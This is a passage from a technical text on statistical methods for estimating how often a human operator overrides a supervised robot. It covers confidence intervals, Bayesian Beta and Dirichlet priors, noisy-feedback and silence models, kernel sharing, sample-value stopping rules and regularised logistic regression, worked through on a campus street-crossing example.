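The third row shows that five clean runs cannot rule out an operator who overrides half the time. An operator who decided each crossing by a coin toss would let all five pass 3.1% of the time (1 in 32), just above the 2.5% cut-off.

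The 95% means that if many robots computed intervals this way from their own logs, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the operator's true rate. Saying that this operator's rate has a 95% chance of lying below 0.522 would also require a prior.

The more familiar interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, fails when there are no events. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) notes that it then collapses to the single point zero, as if the rate were certain. That paper uses the Wilson interval, which goes from 0 to 0.434 for five clean runs. The Wilson interval is narrower than the exact interval, but its coverage is only approximately 95%. *CORE-RL* (2026) bounds the failure rates of learned controllers with the exact interval because that interval's guarantee holds at every sample size.

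Only the upper limit matters when deciding whether to give a robot more autonomy. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended a shortcut to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. After $n$ operations without it, the upper 95% limit on its probability is about $3/n$. The rule is meant for $n$ above 30. For five clean runs it gives 0.6, while the exact one-sided limit is 0.451. It works well at larger counts. For example, the exact calculation requires 59 clean runs in a row to bring the limit below 0.05, and the shortcut gives 60.

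All these intervals assume that the crossings are independent. *CORE-RL* can make its trials independent by resetting its simulator before each one, which isn't possible on a real street. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, warns that a shared setup, a shared operator or continuous operation can make trials correlated. Five crossings in the same quiet fifteen minutes, under the same relaxed operator, therefore provide less evidence than five spread over a month.

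*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes a correction for correlated data, which replaces $n$ in the interval with an effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{\widehat{\text{var}}(\hat p)}$$

The denominator is the variance of the estimated rate, allowing for the correlation. If overrides cluster by afternoon enough to double this variance compared with independent crossings, 20 crossings count as 10. The formula is undefined for the third row, because a record without overrides makes it 0/0. A cautious designer could count afternoons there instead of crossings. If all five clean runs came from one afternoon, the upper limit would then be 0.975, which excludes almost no possible rates.

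### Choosing the size of a cell

Each row of the table is a cell, a group of crossings that the robot counts together. Designers set the number of cells by choosing which features to record and how finely to divide them.

Dividing the data into finer cells soon leaves too little in each. If the campus robot also split its crossings by rain, darkness and whether a cyclist was waiting, its four cells would become 32, more than the 29 crossings in the log. In the navigation experiment, Basich and colleagues described an intersection by whether there were pedestrians, whether something blocked the view, and how many other vehicles there were, from none to four, which makes 20 combinations. Adding the features that their car recorded but did not at first use would multiply this by 96, to 1,920, before counting the different intersections, headings and manoeuvres.

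Large cells fill up faster but can mix situations that the operator treats differently. Suppose the designers drop the view from the campus robot's log and merge the two rows for light traffic:

$$\frac{1+2}{20+4} = \frac{3}{24} = 0.125$$

The merged override rate is an average of the rates for a clear view (0.05) and a poor view (0.5), weighted towards the clear view because the robot crossed more often in those conditions. It describes neither situation well. With the stricter penalty of 30 for an override, manual control becomes preferable to supervision once the override rate passes 0.3. Using the separate rates, the robot would cross under supervision when the view is clear and hand over control when it is poor, but using the merged rate, it would cross under supervision in both conditions.

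The merged rate would also change with the weather. If fog made the view poor for half of the crossings, the rate would rise towards 0.275 even if the operator responded to each view as before.

The difference in rates is only weak evidence that the operator treats the two views differently. If the three overrides had fallen at random among the 24 crossings, two or more would have landed in the four poor-view crossings about 6% of the time. Keeping the rows separate is still safer, because wrongly merging them could lead the robot to attempt crossings that the operator would often have to stop.

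Merging does no harm when the operator ignores the feature. In the navigation experiment, the basic rules for overriding at intersections depended on the manoeuvre, the pedestrians, the view and the number of vehicles, but not on which intersection it was, so a robot could have pooled all the intersections. It would have had to keep the manoeuvres separate, because the simulated operator tolerated right turns in conditions where they stopped left turns.

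Designers rarely know such rules beforehand, so Basich and colleagues start with large cells and let the software split them. The software looks for states in which, for at least one action, no signal has a high enough estimated probability. It then searches the unused features for one that separates the responses better, and adds it only if predictions improve enough on data held back from the search. If the threshold were 0.9, the merged light-traffic row would fall short, because its most likely signal, no response, has a probability of only 0.875. Adding the view feature back would raise this figure to 0.95 in the clear-view cell.

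The poor-view cell would remain at 0.5, which might mean that another feature is missing, but four crossings are too few to tell. The method skips states with too little data because they can look unpredictable by chance.

### What unlimited data would guarantee

Basich and colleagues prove in their journal paper that the estimated profile for a situation converges to the operator's true distribution as the number of signals grows, provided that each signal is drawn independently from one fixed distribution. A second result extends this to the whole system if the robot keeps receiving signals indefinitely in every situation. One more signal then eventually has almost no expected value, because it would not change the robot's choice of level.

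The first result follows from the law of large numbers. Score each override as 1 and each clean run as 0, so that the override rate is the average score. If the true rate is $p$, a single score has mean $p$ and variance $p(1-p)$. The average of $n$ independent scores has the same mean but only $1/n$ of the variance, and Chebyshev's inequality then limits the chance of an error larger than any chosen $\varepsilon$:

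$$P\big(|\hat p - p| > \varepsilon\big) \le \frac{p(1-p)}{n\,\varepsilon^2}$$

The right-hand side shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, however small $\varepsilon$ is. Adding one to each count moves the estimate by at most $1/(n+2)$, which also shrinks to zero. There are finitely many situations, so the whole profile converges if the estimate converges in each one.

Most of the difficulties that arise with real operators break one of the assumptions:

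| Difficulty | Assumption it breaks | What happens to the count |
|---|---|---|
| The operator has good and bad afternoons | Independent draws | It converges more slowly than the intervals suggest |
| The operator reacts to something the robot doesn't record | Fixed distribution, if that condition becomes more or less common | It averages over conditions that call for different levels |
| Several operators disagree | One distribution | It settles on a blend, weighted by who supervised most |
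| The operator changes over time | Fixed distribution | It mixes old behaviour with new |
| The robot avoids a situation | Endless visits | It stays where it was at the last visit |

Purely random slips by the operator don't violate these assumptions. The estimated override rate then converges to how often the operator actually overrides, slips included, rather than how often they intend to. Basich and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed distribution may be unrealistic at first, while operators are getting to know the robot. They expect responses to settle eventually, after which early mistakes affect the estimate less and less.

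The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so "eventually" could be a long time. The variance formula gives a rate for a single cell if its assumptions hold. With a true override rate of 0.2, the typical error is about 0.18 after five crossings and 0.04 after 100. Comparing two cells takes more data. *Physical AI* estimates that distinguishing success rates of 0.6 and 0.7 takes about 356 independent trials of each policy, with a 5% significance level and 80% power. By symmetry, the same number applies to override rates of 0.3 and 0.4 in two situations. A robot needs longer to collect this data when a situation is rare. If one crossing in 200 combines heavy traffic with a poor view, 100 visits to that cell will take about 20,000 crossings.

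### When counting is the right choice

*Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (Rabiee, Basich and colleagues, 2021) compared two planners. One counted past failures on each link of the robot's map. The other predicted failures from camera images, using neural networks trained beforehand in different surroundings.

| Setting | Tasks | Completed with counts | Completed with learned predictor |
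|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor maze, real robot | 11 | 73% | 100% |
| Floor of a building, real robot | 20 | 80% | 100% |
| Simulated city | 100 | 83% | 97% |

The counting planner had to fail on a link before it could learn to avoid that link, and some failures, such as collisions, ended the task. The comparison put counting at a disadvantage because every test took place somewhere new to the robot, where all its counts started without data. Counts tied to particular places also can't be reused in another building.

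On the simulated tasks that both planners completed, their travel times were almost the same. The researchers compared those times with those of an ideal planner that knew the true failure probability of every link. They obtained those probabilities by having the robot drive each link many times and counting the failures.

Counting therefore works well when the robot has few situations to distinguish and meets each one often, as a delivery robot on a fixed daily route might. It also helps when someone outside the engineering team has to check the figures. A safety officer who doubts the 0.05 estimate for light traffic and a clear view can pull the 20 records, find the one override and read what happened. In the campus robot's present log, only that row has enough crossings to make such a check worthwhile. The robot could collect more data for the other rows by crossing more often under supervision,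 or it could use evidence from similar situations, which requires a model that generalises across them.

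## Bayesian estimates of acceptability

After five clean runs in heavy traffic with a clear view, the campus robot can estimate the operator's override rate as 0, from the raw count, or as 0.143, by adding one to each count. Neither estimate gives the probability that the operator would override fewer than, say, 15% of such crossings. The robot can calculate that probability with Bayesian inference, by keeping a probability distribution over the operator's possible override rates and updating it after every crossing. The result depends on what the designers assume about operators, and two common assumptions lead to very different conclusions from the same five runs.

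### A distribution over override rates

With two possible signals, the usual choice is a Beta distribution. It has two parameters, $a$ and $b$, and gives each override rate $p$ a density proportional to:

$$p^{\,a-1}(1-p)^{\,b-1}$$

Updating it takes only addition. Each override multiplies the density by $p$ and each clean run multiplies it by $1-p$, so $k$ overrides in $n$ crossings change the distribution as follows:

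$$\text{Beta}(a,\,b) \;\rightarrow\; \text{Beta}(a+k,\; b+n-k)$$

The mean of the distribution is $a/(a+b)$. Suppose the designers start from Beta(1, 1), the uniform prior, under which every override rate is equally likely. The mean after $n$ crossings is then $(k+1)/(n+2)$, which is the add-one estimate. The robot now also has the rest of the distribution, from which it can calculate the probability that the override rate is below 0.15:

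| Traffic | View | Overrides / crossings | Posterior | Mean | Probability that the rate is below 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Clear | 1 / 20 | Beta(2, 20) | 0.091 | 0.845 |
| Light | Poor | 2 / 4 | Beta(3, 3) | 0.5 | 0.027 |
| Heavy | Clear | 0 / 5 | Beta(1, 6) | 0.143 | 0.623 |
| Heavy | Poor | 0 / 0 | Beta(1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.15 |

The third row is the easiest to check by hand. The density of Beta(1, 6) is $6(1-p)^5$, so the probability is:

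$$\int_0^{0.15} 6(1-p)^5\,dp = 1 - 0.85^6 = 0.623$$

The two situations with a mean of 0.5 differ in the last column. With a poor view in light traffic, the robot has seen two overrides in four crossings, so an override rate below 0.15 is very unlikely. It has seen no crossings with a poor view in heavy traffic, so the 0.15 in that column comes from the prior alone.

Given the uniform prior, the posterior distribution also shows a 95% chance that the operator's override rate in heavy traffic with a clear view is below 0.393. A confidence interval does not allow this kind of statement about the probability that the rate lies in a given range.

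### How many clean runs are enough

If every one of $n$ crossings is a clean run, the posterior is Beta(1, $n+1$), and the probability that the override rate is below some limit $x$ is $1-(1-x)^{n+1}$. Setting this to at least 0.95 and solving for $n$ gives:

$$n \;\ge\; \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-x)} - 1$$

For a limit of 0.15 the right-hand side is 17.4, so the robot needs 18 clean runs. For a limit of 0.05 it needs 58, one fewer than the 59 that the exact confidence limit required, because the uniform prior has the same effect here as one extra clean run.

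A single override makes the requirement much longer:

| Limit on the override rate | Crossings needed with no overrides | Crossings needed with one override |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 8 | 13 |
| 0.15 | 18 | 29 |
| 0.05 | 58 | 92 |

The log has one override in 20 crossings made in light traffic with a clear view. Nine more crossings in these conditions without an override would give 95% confidence that the override rate is below 0.15.

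These numbers depend heavily on the prior. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2023), in *A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort*, built a system that chooses, for each task, between a human driving the robot remotely and an autonomous controller. Before collecting any data, they gave each autonomous controller an expected success rate of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.35. The matching Beta distribution has parameters 0.245 and 0.0612, which together weigh less than a third of one observation. It still amounts to assuming that a controller nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails, because most of its probability lies close to 0 or 1. If this prior were applied to the campus robot's clean runs, five of them would put the probability of a rate below 0.15 at about 0.98, enough to pass the 95% test. Under the uniform prior, the robot needs 18. Anyone who sets a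 clean-run requirement should therefore state the prior and check whether the conclusion holds under a different one.

### More than two signals

The Dirichlet distribution extends the Beta to any number of signals. It has one parameter $a_\sigma$ for each signal $\sigma$, and each response adds one to the parameter of the signal received, which gives:

$$\hat\lambda(\sigma \mid s,a,l) = \frac{a_\sigma + n_\sigma}{\sum_{\sigma'} (a_{\sigma'} + n_{\sigma'})}$$

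With a Dirichlet prior, the estimated chance of an override need not depend on how many kinds of override the robot records, as it does with add-one smoothing. Designers can give braking and accelerating a parameter of 0.5 each and give the "no response" outcome a parameter of 1. The chance of an override of either kind then has the same Beta(1, 1) prior as before. In heavy traffic with a clear view, the estimate of that chance is $(0.5+0.5)/7 = 0.143$, as it was with a single kind.

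### One true answer and noisy reports

The Beta model lets an operator's override rate take any value between 0 and 1. Another approach assumes that every situation has one true answer, acceptable or unacceptable, and that the operator sometimes gives the wrong one.

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, used this approach to combine human feedback with reinforcement learning. Their learner sometimes received a label of "right" or "wrong" after an action. They assumed that the person giving the labels knows the right answer and that each label matches it with probability $C$, independently of the others. If the action is right, the probability of $r$ favourable and $w$ unfavourable labels is proportional to $C^r(1-C)^w$. If it is wrong, $C$ and $1-C$ change places. With even odds at the start, Bayes' rule gives:

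$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{C^{d}}{C^{d} + (1-C)^{d}}, \qquad d = r - w$$

Applying this to the campus robot means counting each clean run as a favourable report and each override as an unfavourable one. If reports are right 90% of the time, five clean runs give odds of $9^5$, or 59,049 to 1, that the crossing is acceptable, which is a probability of 0.99998. The Beta model gave a probability of 0.623 that the override rate is below 0.15.

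The difference comes entirely from the prior. If reports are right 90% of the time, the operator's override rate can only be 0.1 for acceptable crossings or 0.9 for unacceptable ones, so the noisy-report model is equivalent to a prior with half its weight on each rate. Five clean runs are more than enough to rule out 0.9. They do much less to rule out 0.2 or 0.3, but the noisy-report model gives those rates no prior weight.

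The Beta model estimates how often this operator will override in this situation, errors included, while the noisy-report model estimates whether the operator, errors aside, finds the crossing acceptable. A planner that has to weigh the burden of overrides needs the override rate. Basich and colleagues distinguish their work from policy shaping in the same way. They aim to predict the person's feedback, while Griffith and colleagues infer which behaviour the person thinks is correct.

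The noisy-report formula also does not reflect the amount of evidence. It depends only on the surplus $d$, so it gives 0.5 for two overrides in four crossings, for 200 in 400, and for no crossings at all.

Griffith and colleagues tested their method on small versions of the computer games Pac-Man and Frogger. They used a simulated teacher and set its error rate themselves, so the model's assumptions were guaranteed to hold. In one experiment the teacher was right 80% of the time, and the learner assumed a rate of 55%, 80% or 100%. At 55% it learned barely faster than without feedback. At 100% it learned faster than with the correct value, though the researchers warned that overestimating $C$ can produce a worse policy when feedback is rare. Their learner could tolerate some overconfidence because it also collected points from the game, which would eventually reveal a bad action, but a robot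 has no second source of evidence about what its operator will accept.

Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, repeated the Pac-Man test with 26 people, who watched videos of the game and judged each move. The study set $C$ to 0.7, so five favourable reports on a move gave a probability of 0.986 that it was good. Average scores were higher with the people's labels than with a simulated teacher's, at 462 against 444 on one board and 413 against 372 on the other. The simulated teacher knew only one winning strategy and marked moves from other winning strategies as wrong, so its labels appeared to report whether a move was good but recorded its preference among several good moves.

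Cederborg and colleagues also point out that the independence assumption is only an approximation, because someone who misjudges an action once is more likely to misjudge it again. An operator who always underestimates how fast electric cars approach could let five crossings pass for that reason, and the formula would count this one mistake as five independent reports.

### When the robot lacks a feature that the operator uses

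*Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* gives the example of a robot that can open doors by pushing but not by pulling. If the robot cannot tell push doors from pull doors, an operator who correctly approves only the push doors will seem to respond at random.

Suppose that the robot asks about 50 doors, of which 35 open with a push, and that the operator never makes a mistake. The robot represents all 50 doors as the same situation, so its log has 35 approvals and 15 disapprovals for that situation. With a uniform prior, the Beta model estimates the chance of approval at 36/52, or 0.69. The noisy-report model, with $C = 0.9$, treats the 15 disapprovals as operator errors, although all of them were correct, and the surplus of 20 approvals gives odds of about $10^{19}$ to 1 that opening doors is acceptable.

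Neither figure is right for any particular door, since the operator's true chance of approving is always 0 or 1. But the Beta estimate still includes a 31% chance of refusal, which the planner can allow for. It also shows that responses in this situation are hard to predict, which prompts the software of Basich and colleagues to search for a missing feature. The noisy-report model hides both the chance of refusal and the unpredictability, most completely where the robot has the most data, because a larger log with the same mix of responses has a larger surplus. At a crosswalk, the overrides it treats as errors might be the ones where the operator saw black ice.

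Designers who want to use the noisy-report model can allow for the possibility that it is wrong. They might start with 90% confidence that each situation has one true answer and leave 10% for the possibility that the approval rate could be anything. The 50 responses about doors are roughly 700 times as probable if the rate could be anything, so the 10% rises to about 99%. This is strong evidence that the reports are not just noisy, although it doesn't show what the operator is looking at. The safeguard only works with mixed responses. Five clean runs alone are about 1.8 times as probable if the crossing has one true answer, so the 10% falls to about 6%.

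### Inferring what silence means

Counting a clean run as a favourable report gives silence the same weight as a spoken yes. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, model silence separately. In their model, a trainer judges an action and makes an error with probability $\varepsilon$. The trainer then stays silent with probability $\mu^+$ after judging the action correct, and $\mu^-$ after judging it incorrect. The chance of silence is therefore:

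$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{correct}) = (1-\varepsilon)\mu^+ + \varepsilon\mu^-$$

$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{incorrect}) = \varepsilon\mu^+ + (1-\varepsilon)\mu^-$$

Silence is evidence that an action was correct if the trainer is more likely to stay silent after a correct action than after an incorrect one, and evidence against it if the opposite is true. When a dog trainer gives treats but never scolds, for example, silence suggests the dog did something wrong. In two online studies, Loftin and colleagues found that trainers rewarded correct actions and mostly ignored incorrect ones in 125 of 227 sessions. They did the reverse in only 6, and usually responded to both in another 93.

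A supervising operator is in the rare position of those six, because the only signal available is an override. In the model's terms $\mu^+$ is 1, and $\mu^-$ is the chance that the operator lets pass a crossing they judge unacceptable. Take an error rate of 0.1 and compare an attentive operator, with $\mu^- = 0.1$, with a distracted one, with $\mu^- = 0.8$:

| | Attentive operator | Distracted operator |
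|---|---|---|
| Chance of silence if the crossing is acceptable | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Chance of silence if it is unacceptable | 0.19 | 0.82 |
| Probability that it is acceptable after five clean runs | 0.9996 | 0.71 |
| Clean runs needed to outweigh one override | 2 | 13 |

An override carries the same weight from both operators, since it is nine times as likely for an unacceptable crossing as for an acceptable one. Only the weight of silence differs between them. The policy-shaping formula, in which one clean run always cancels one override, gives clean runs too much weight in both cases. If nobody is watching, $\mu^-$ is also 1, so silence is equally likely whether or not the crossing is acceptable, and a clean run provides no evidence.

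The robot usually doesn't know $\mu^-$, but it can sometimes infer it. An earlier paper by Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, describes an algorithm that starts from observations where explicit feedback has already shown which action is correct. It measures how often the trainer stayed silent there after correct and incorrect actions, and uses these rates to interpret silence elsewhere. They tested it with people, many of them amateur dog trainers, who taught an animated dog to chase rats out of a field. With this algorithm, 50% of sessions ended with the dog making the right move every time, compared with 23% for a version that assumed trainers nearly always respond.

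A robot with verified autonomy can use the same method. It can ask the operator about some crossings and compare how often they refuse with how often they override similar crossings under supervision. If an operator often refuses a crossing when asked but rarely stops it, the lack of an override is weak evidence that they find it acceptable. The comparison is imperfect, because a refusal concerns a plan and an override concerns behaviour under way, but it needs no new equipment. The robot could also observe the operator's nonverbal behaviour. In *Towards Better Robot Learners*, Candon is investigating how robots can learn from such behaviour together with explicit feedback.

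Asking people to use silence in a particular way may not help. In the study by Cederborg and colleagues, participants were silent 30% of the time, and the learner did best when it treated silence as approval, even when the researchers had told participants that silence would count as criticism. This was partly because the moves in the videos were better than random, so a learner given "good" for every move also did better than one given "bad" for every move. A log of supervised crossings could mislead the robot's designers in the same way. If most of what the robot attempts is harmless, treating silence as approval will look accurate whether or not the operator is paying attention.

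### Borrowing evidence from similar situations

So far each situation has had its own distribution, and heavy traffic with a poor view has had no data. In *Continuous Correlated Beta Processes*, Goetschalckx, Poupart and Hoey let situations share evidence. One of their examples is a stroke patient who pushes a handle against varying resistance. A success at one resistance is evidence about the chance of success at nearby ones, though recovery can be irregular enough that this chance doesn't always fall steadily as resistance rises.

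In their method, a response in one situation adds one to the count there and a fraction to the counts elsewhere. A function called a kernel, $K(x_i, x)$, sets the fraction, from 0 for unrelated situations to 1 for situations that share the same rate:

$$a(x) = a_0 + \sum_{i\,:\,\text{override}} K(x_i, x), \qquad b(x) = b_0 + \sum_{i\,:\,\text{clean run}} K(x_i, x)$$

The campus robot could use a kernel of 0.5 between situations that differ in one feature and 0.25 between those that differ in both. Heavy traffic with a poor view would then receive half of the four crossings in light traffic with a poor view, half of the five in heavy traffic with a clear view, and a quarter of the 20 in light traffic with a clear view. That makes 1.25 overrides and 8.25 clean runs. With the uniform prior, the estimated override rate is $2.25/11.5 = 0.196$. A narrower kernel, of 0.1 and 0.01, changes the estimates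 a great deal:

| Traffic | View | No sharing | Narrow kernel | Wide kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Clear | 0.091 | 0.096 | 0.113 |
| Light | Poor | 0.5 | 0.385 | 0.203 |
| Heavy | Clear | 0.143 | 0.124 | 0.111 |
| Heavy | Poor | 0.5 | 0.390 | 0.196 |

The wide kernel looks too wide. It cuts the estimate for light traffic with a poor view from 0.5 to 0.203, mostly because of clean runs with a clear view, which repeats the mistake of merging the two rows. It also makes heavy traffic with a poor view look slightly safer than light traffic with a poor view, which nothing in the log supports. An operator may tolerate either difficulty alone but stop every crossing that has both, and no kernel based on similarity can predict this before the robot has tried such a crossing.

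Goetschalckx and colleagues acknowledge that their update does not follow Bayes' rule. They defend it by arguing that the main alternatives, such as logistic Gaussian processes, also need approximations, and that their method takes far less computing time. Its computing time grows in proportion to the number of observations, while that of Gaussian processes grows with the cube of that number. The two methods had similar errors in a test on a simulated curve. On images of handwritten digits, the correlated Beta method misclassified 3% with the best kernel width, about as few as the Gaussian process. But it misclassified 11% with the width that best fitted the training data, so the researchers recommend choosing the width on held-out data.

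Rigter and colleagues used correlated Beta processes on robots, but recorded task success rather than operator approval. Their robot estimated each controller's chance of success from the starting position and asked for human control when it expected this to result in a lower penalty. Each demonstration added 1 to the penalty and each failure added 5. In a simulated task of pushing a block along a table, the total penalty over 1,200 attempts averaged between 758 and 820, depending on how readily the robot tried its own controller. Fixed schedules, with 200 to 400 human demonstrations followed by autonomous control, had penalties of 934 or more. In simulated navigation, which was easier to learn, the best fixed schedule had a slightly lower penalty than the method, at 349 against 358. On a real robot driving through a half-closed door, the method's penalty was 442, against 517 for a fixed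 schedule with the same number of demonstrations, but the team ran each only once.

They assigned a task's outcome to every state the robot passed through, so a single attempt could contribute up to 50 outcomes. This would be risky in a competence model because it makes the resulting distribution too narrow, as it would be if the campus robot counted control steps instead of crossings. For the controller that was still learning, they also used only the latest 50 tasks, which is one way to discard old evidence.

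The noisy-report model can generalise too. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz trained a neural network to predict whether an action is right, treating binary feedback as a noisy report of the true answer. Their method matched or beat the alternatives on average in simulation.

### When to stop collecting responses

More responses always narrow the distribution, but they are only worth collecting if they could change what the robot does. The expected value of sample information measures this. It is the expected cost of the best level of autonomy now, minus the expected cost of the best level after one more response:

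$$\text{EVSI} = \min_{l}\, \mathbb{E}[q(l)] \;-\; \sum_{\sigma} P(\sigma)\, \min_{l}\, \mathbb{E}[q(l) \mid \sigma]$$

Basich and colleagues write the formula with maxima, which suit rewards, but costs require minima. In their theory, the robot explores until this value falls below a small fixed threshold in every situation, then keeps to the level that looks best.

Take the stricter penalty of 30 for an override, so that a supervised crossing costs $1 + 30p$ and manual control costs 10. After one clean run, the uniform prior has become Beta(1, 2), with a mean of 1/3. Supervision would cost 11, so manual control is better. Another clean run, which has a probability of 2/3, would lower the mean to 1/4 and the cost of supervision to 8.5. An override would leave manual control as the best choice. The value of one more response is therefore:

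$$10 - \left(\tfrac{2}{3} \times 8.5 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 10\right) = 1$$

The same calculation for other numbers of clean runs, under both models, gives:

| Clean runs so far | Value of one more response, uniform prior | Value of one more response, noisy reports with $C = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

Under the noisy-report model, the robot has nothing more to learn from a single response after two clean runs. If the model is wrong about the operator, the rule will stop the robot before it gathers the evidence that would show the error.

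The zero at the top of the uniform column reflects a weakness in the rule itself. With no data, supervision has an expected cost of 16, and one clean run would lower it only to 11, still above manual control. No single response can change the decision, so a robot that applied the rule literally would never try the crossing. Two clean runs in a row, which have a probability of 1/3, would change it. Trying for them and stopping at the first override costs an average of 6.5 more than manual control. It also saves an average of 0.5 on each later crossing, so the savings match the extra cost after 13 later crossings. The rule needs either a minimum number of responses or a calculation that looks several responses ahead.

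Rigter and colleagues avoided the problem by making their robot optimistic. It subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the estimated failure rate before it compares costs. If the campus robot subtracted one standard deviation, its estimate for the untried situation would fall from 0.5 to 0.21, supervision would appear to cost 7.3, and the robot would attempt the crossing. In light traffic with a poor view, where it has been overridden in two of four crossings, the distribution is narrower, so the estimate would fall only to 0.31. Supervision would then appear to cost 10.3, and the robot would hand over control.

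How much evidence is enough also depends on the decision. In heavy traffic with a clear view, the robot has had five clean runs, so one more response could not reverse the choice between supervision and manual control. But there is still a 38% chance that the operator's override rate is 0.15 or higher. If the designers want to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.15 before they let the robot ask to cross alone, they need 13 more clean runs.

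## Classifiers that predict approvals and overrides, and how to choose an estimator

A table of counts contains no information about heavy traffic with a poor view until the robot has crossed in those conditions. Correlated Beta processes can use evidence from other situations, but designers must decide beforehand how similar two situations are. A classifier learns from the log how much each feature matters, and can then predict the operator's response to any combination of features, even one the robot has never met.

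Basich and colleagues tested a small wheeled robot that had to learn in this way that it could open push doors but not pull doors. On its first route it needed help with a pull door. After its software added door type to the features, the robot avoided that door but tried another pull door further on, because the problem might have been specific to the first one. When the operator refused, the robot switched to a longer route with only push doors. With a table that had one row per door, the robot would have needed a refusal at every pull door in the building to learn to avoid them all.

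### From a table to a function

The simplest such function is logistic regression. For the campus robot under supervision, with override probability $p$, it looks like this:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \cdot \text{heavy} + \beta_2 \cdot \text{poor}$$

The variable "heavy" is 1 in heavy traffic and 0 in light traffic, and "poor" is 1 when the view is poor. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of an override. The model is additive because heavy traffic changes the log-odds by the same amount, $\beta_1$, whatever the view.

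This greatly reduces the data needed when there are many features, but only if their effects are additive. In the navigation experiment, the full list of features gave 1,920 combinations for an intersection. An additive logistic regression would need only 11 numbers: an intercept, three coefficients for pedestrians, blocked view and number of vehicles, two for the weather, and five for the remaining yes-or-no features.

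Basich and colleagues at first used a model between these extremes for the campus robot. In their 2021 version, the feedback profile was a generalised additive model with pairwise terms (GA²M). It learns a curve for each feature and a surface for each pair, so it can represent an operator who minds a poor view only in heavy traffic. They kept a separate dataset for each action, so feedback on opening a door could not affect predictions about crossing a street.

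They also tested whether the software would pick up misleading features. In one simulated building, door colour always matched door size, but the operator cared only about size. A model that relied on colour would have predicted well in that building but failed elsewhere. Over 200 simulated deliveries, the software added the four features that mattered, including door size.

### When no override has been recorded

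Logistic regression can go badly wrong on a log as small as the campus robot's. The usual way to fit it is to choose the coefficients that maximise the log-likelihood:

$$\ell(\beta) = \sum_i \big[\, y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i) \,\big]$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if the operator overrode crossing $i$ and 0 otherwise. The model can match the two light-traffic rows exactly. With a clear view the override rate is 0.05, so $\beta_0 = \ln(0.05/0.95) = -2.94$. With a poor view it is 0.5, which has log-odds of 0, so $\beta_2 = 2.94$.

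That leaves the five clean runs in heavy traffic, which determine $\beta_1$. The lower $\beta_1$ is, the more probable the model makes those clean runs, so the likelihood keeps rising as $\beta_1$ falls and has no maximum. In practice the software stops somewhere. If it stops at $-15$, the prediction for heavy traffic with a poor view is:

$$-2.94 - 15 + 2.94 = -15, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{15}} \approx 0.0000003$$

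The model therefore predicts about one override per three million crossings in a situation where nobody has watched the robot cross. All of its evidence about heavy traffic comes from five crossings with a clear view.

The planner would act on this number. Under the stricter override penalty of 30, a supervised crossing with a poor view has an expected cost of 16 in light traffic but appears to have an expected cost of 1 in heavy traffic. On a foggy day, the robot could therefore lower its expected cost by waiting at the kerb until the traffic got heavier.

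Most statistical software prints a very large standard error for a coefficient like this, which would warn a person reading the output, but a planner that receives only the probability gets no warning.

A penalty on large coefficients prevents the runaway. Ridge regression, the most common version, maximises:

$$\ell(\beta) - \frac{\lambda}{2}\left(\beta_1^2 + \beta_2^2\right)$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. (The letter also stands for the feedback profile, but the two are unrelated.) Fitting the campus log with different strengths gives these override rates:

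| Penalty $\lambda$ | Light, clear | Light, poor | Heavy, clear | Heavy, poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.050 | 0.500 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.050 | 0.493 | 0.005 | 0.081 |
| 0.1 | 0.057 | 0.436 | 0.021 | 0.214 |
| 1 | 0.089 | 0.226 | 0.065 | 0.173 |
| 10 | 0.102 | 0.117 | 0.098 | 0.112 |

In the last column, the estimate rises and then falls as the penalty gets stronger. With a weak penalty, heavy traffic still looks very safe. A strong penalty also shrinks the effect of a poor view, until the estimate for every situation is close to the average rate of 3/29, or 0.103.

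The penalty is equivalent to a prior that each coefficient comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$. With $\lambda = 1$, this means being 95% sure that a feature multiplies the odds of an override by between 1/7 and 7, which seems reasonable for traffic or visibility.

Designers usually choose the penalty by cross-validation, which means fitting the model on part of the log and testing it on the rest. This finds the penalty that works best in situations the robot has already tried. Designers can't use it to check the last column, because the log contains no crossings in heavy traffic with a poor view.

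Knowledge about streets can help more. Designers who are sure that heavy traffic never makes an operator less likely to object can require $\beta_1 \ge 0$. The best permitted value is then zero. Even without a penalty, the estimate for heavy traffic with a poor view rises from almost 0 to 0.5, the same as for light traffic with a poor view. With $\lambda = 1$ it is 0.22.

Like the kernel, these repairs can't predict that an operator who accepts each difficulty alone will object to both together. Adding an interaction term doesn't help until the log includes a case with both difficulties. Before then, every value of the term fits the log equally well if there is no penalty, and with a penalty the best value is zero, which gives the additive prediction again.

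### How a random forest produces a probability

In their journal paper's experiments, Basich and colleagues represented the feedback profile with random forests, using the default settings of a standard software package. A random forest consists of many decision trees. Each tree applies a series of tests to a case's features, such as whether the view is poor, to match it with a group of similar past examples. The tree's estimate is the share of overrides in that group.

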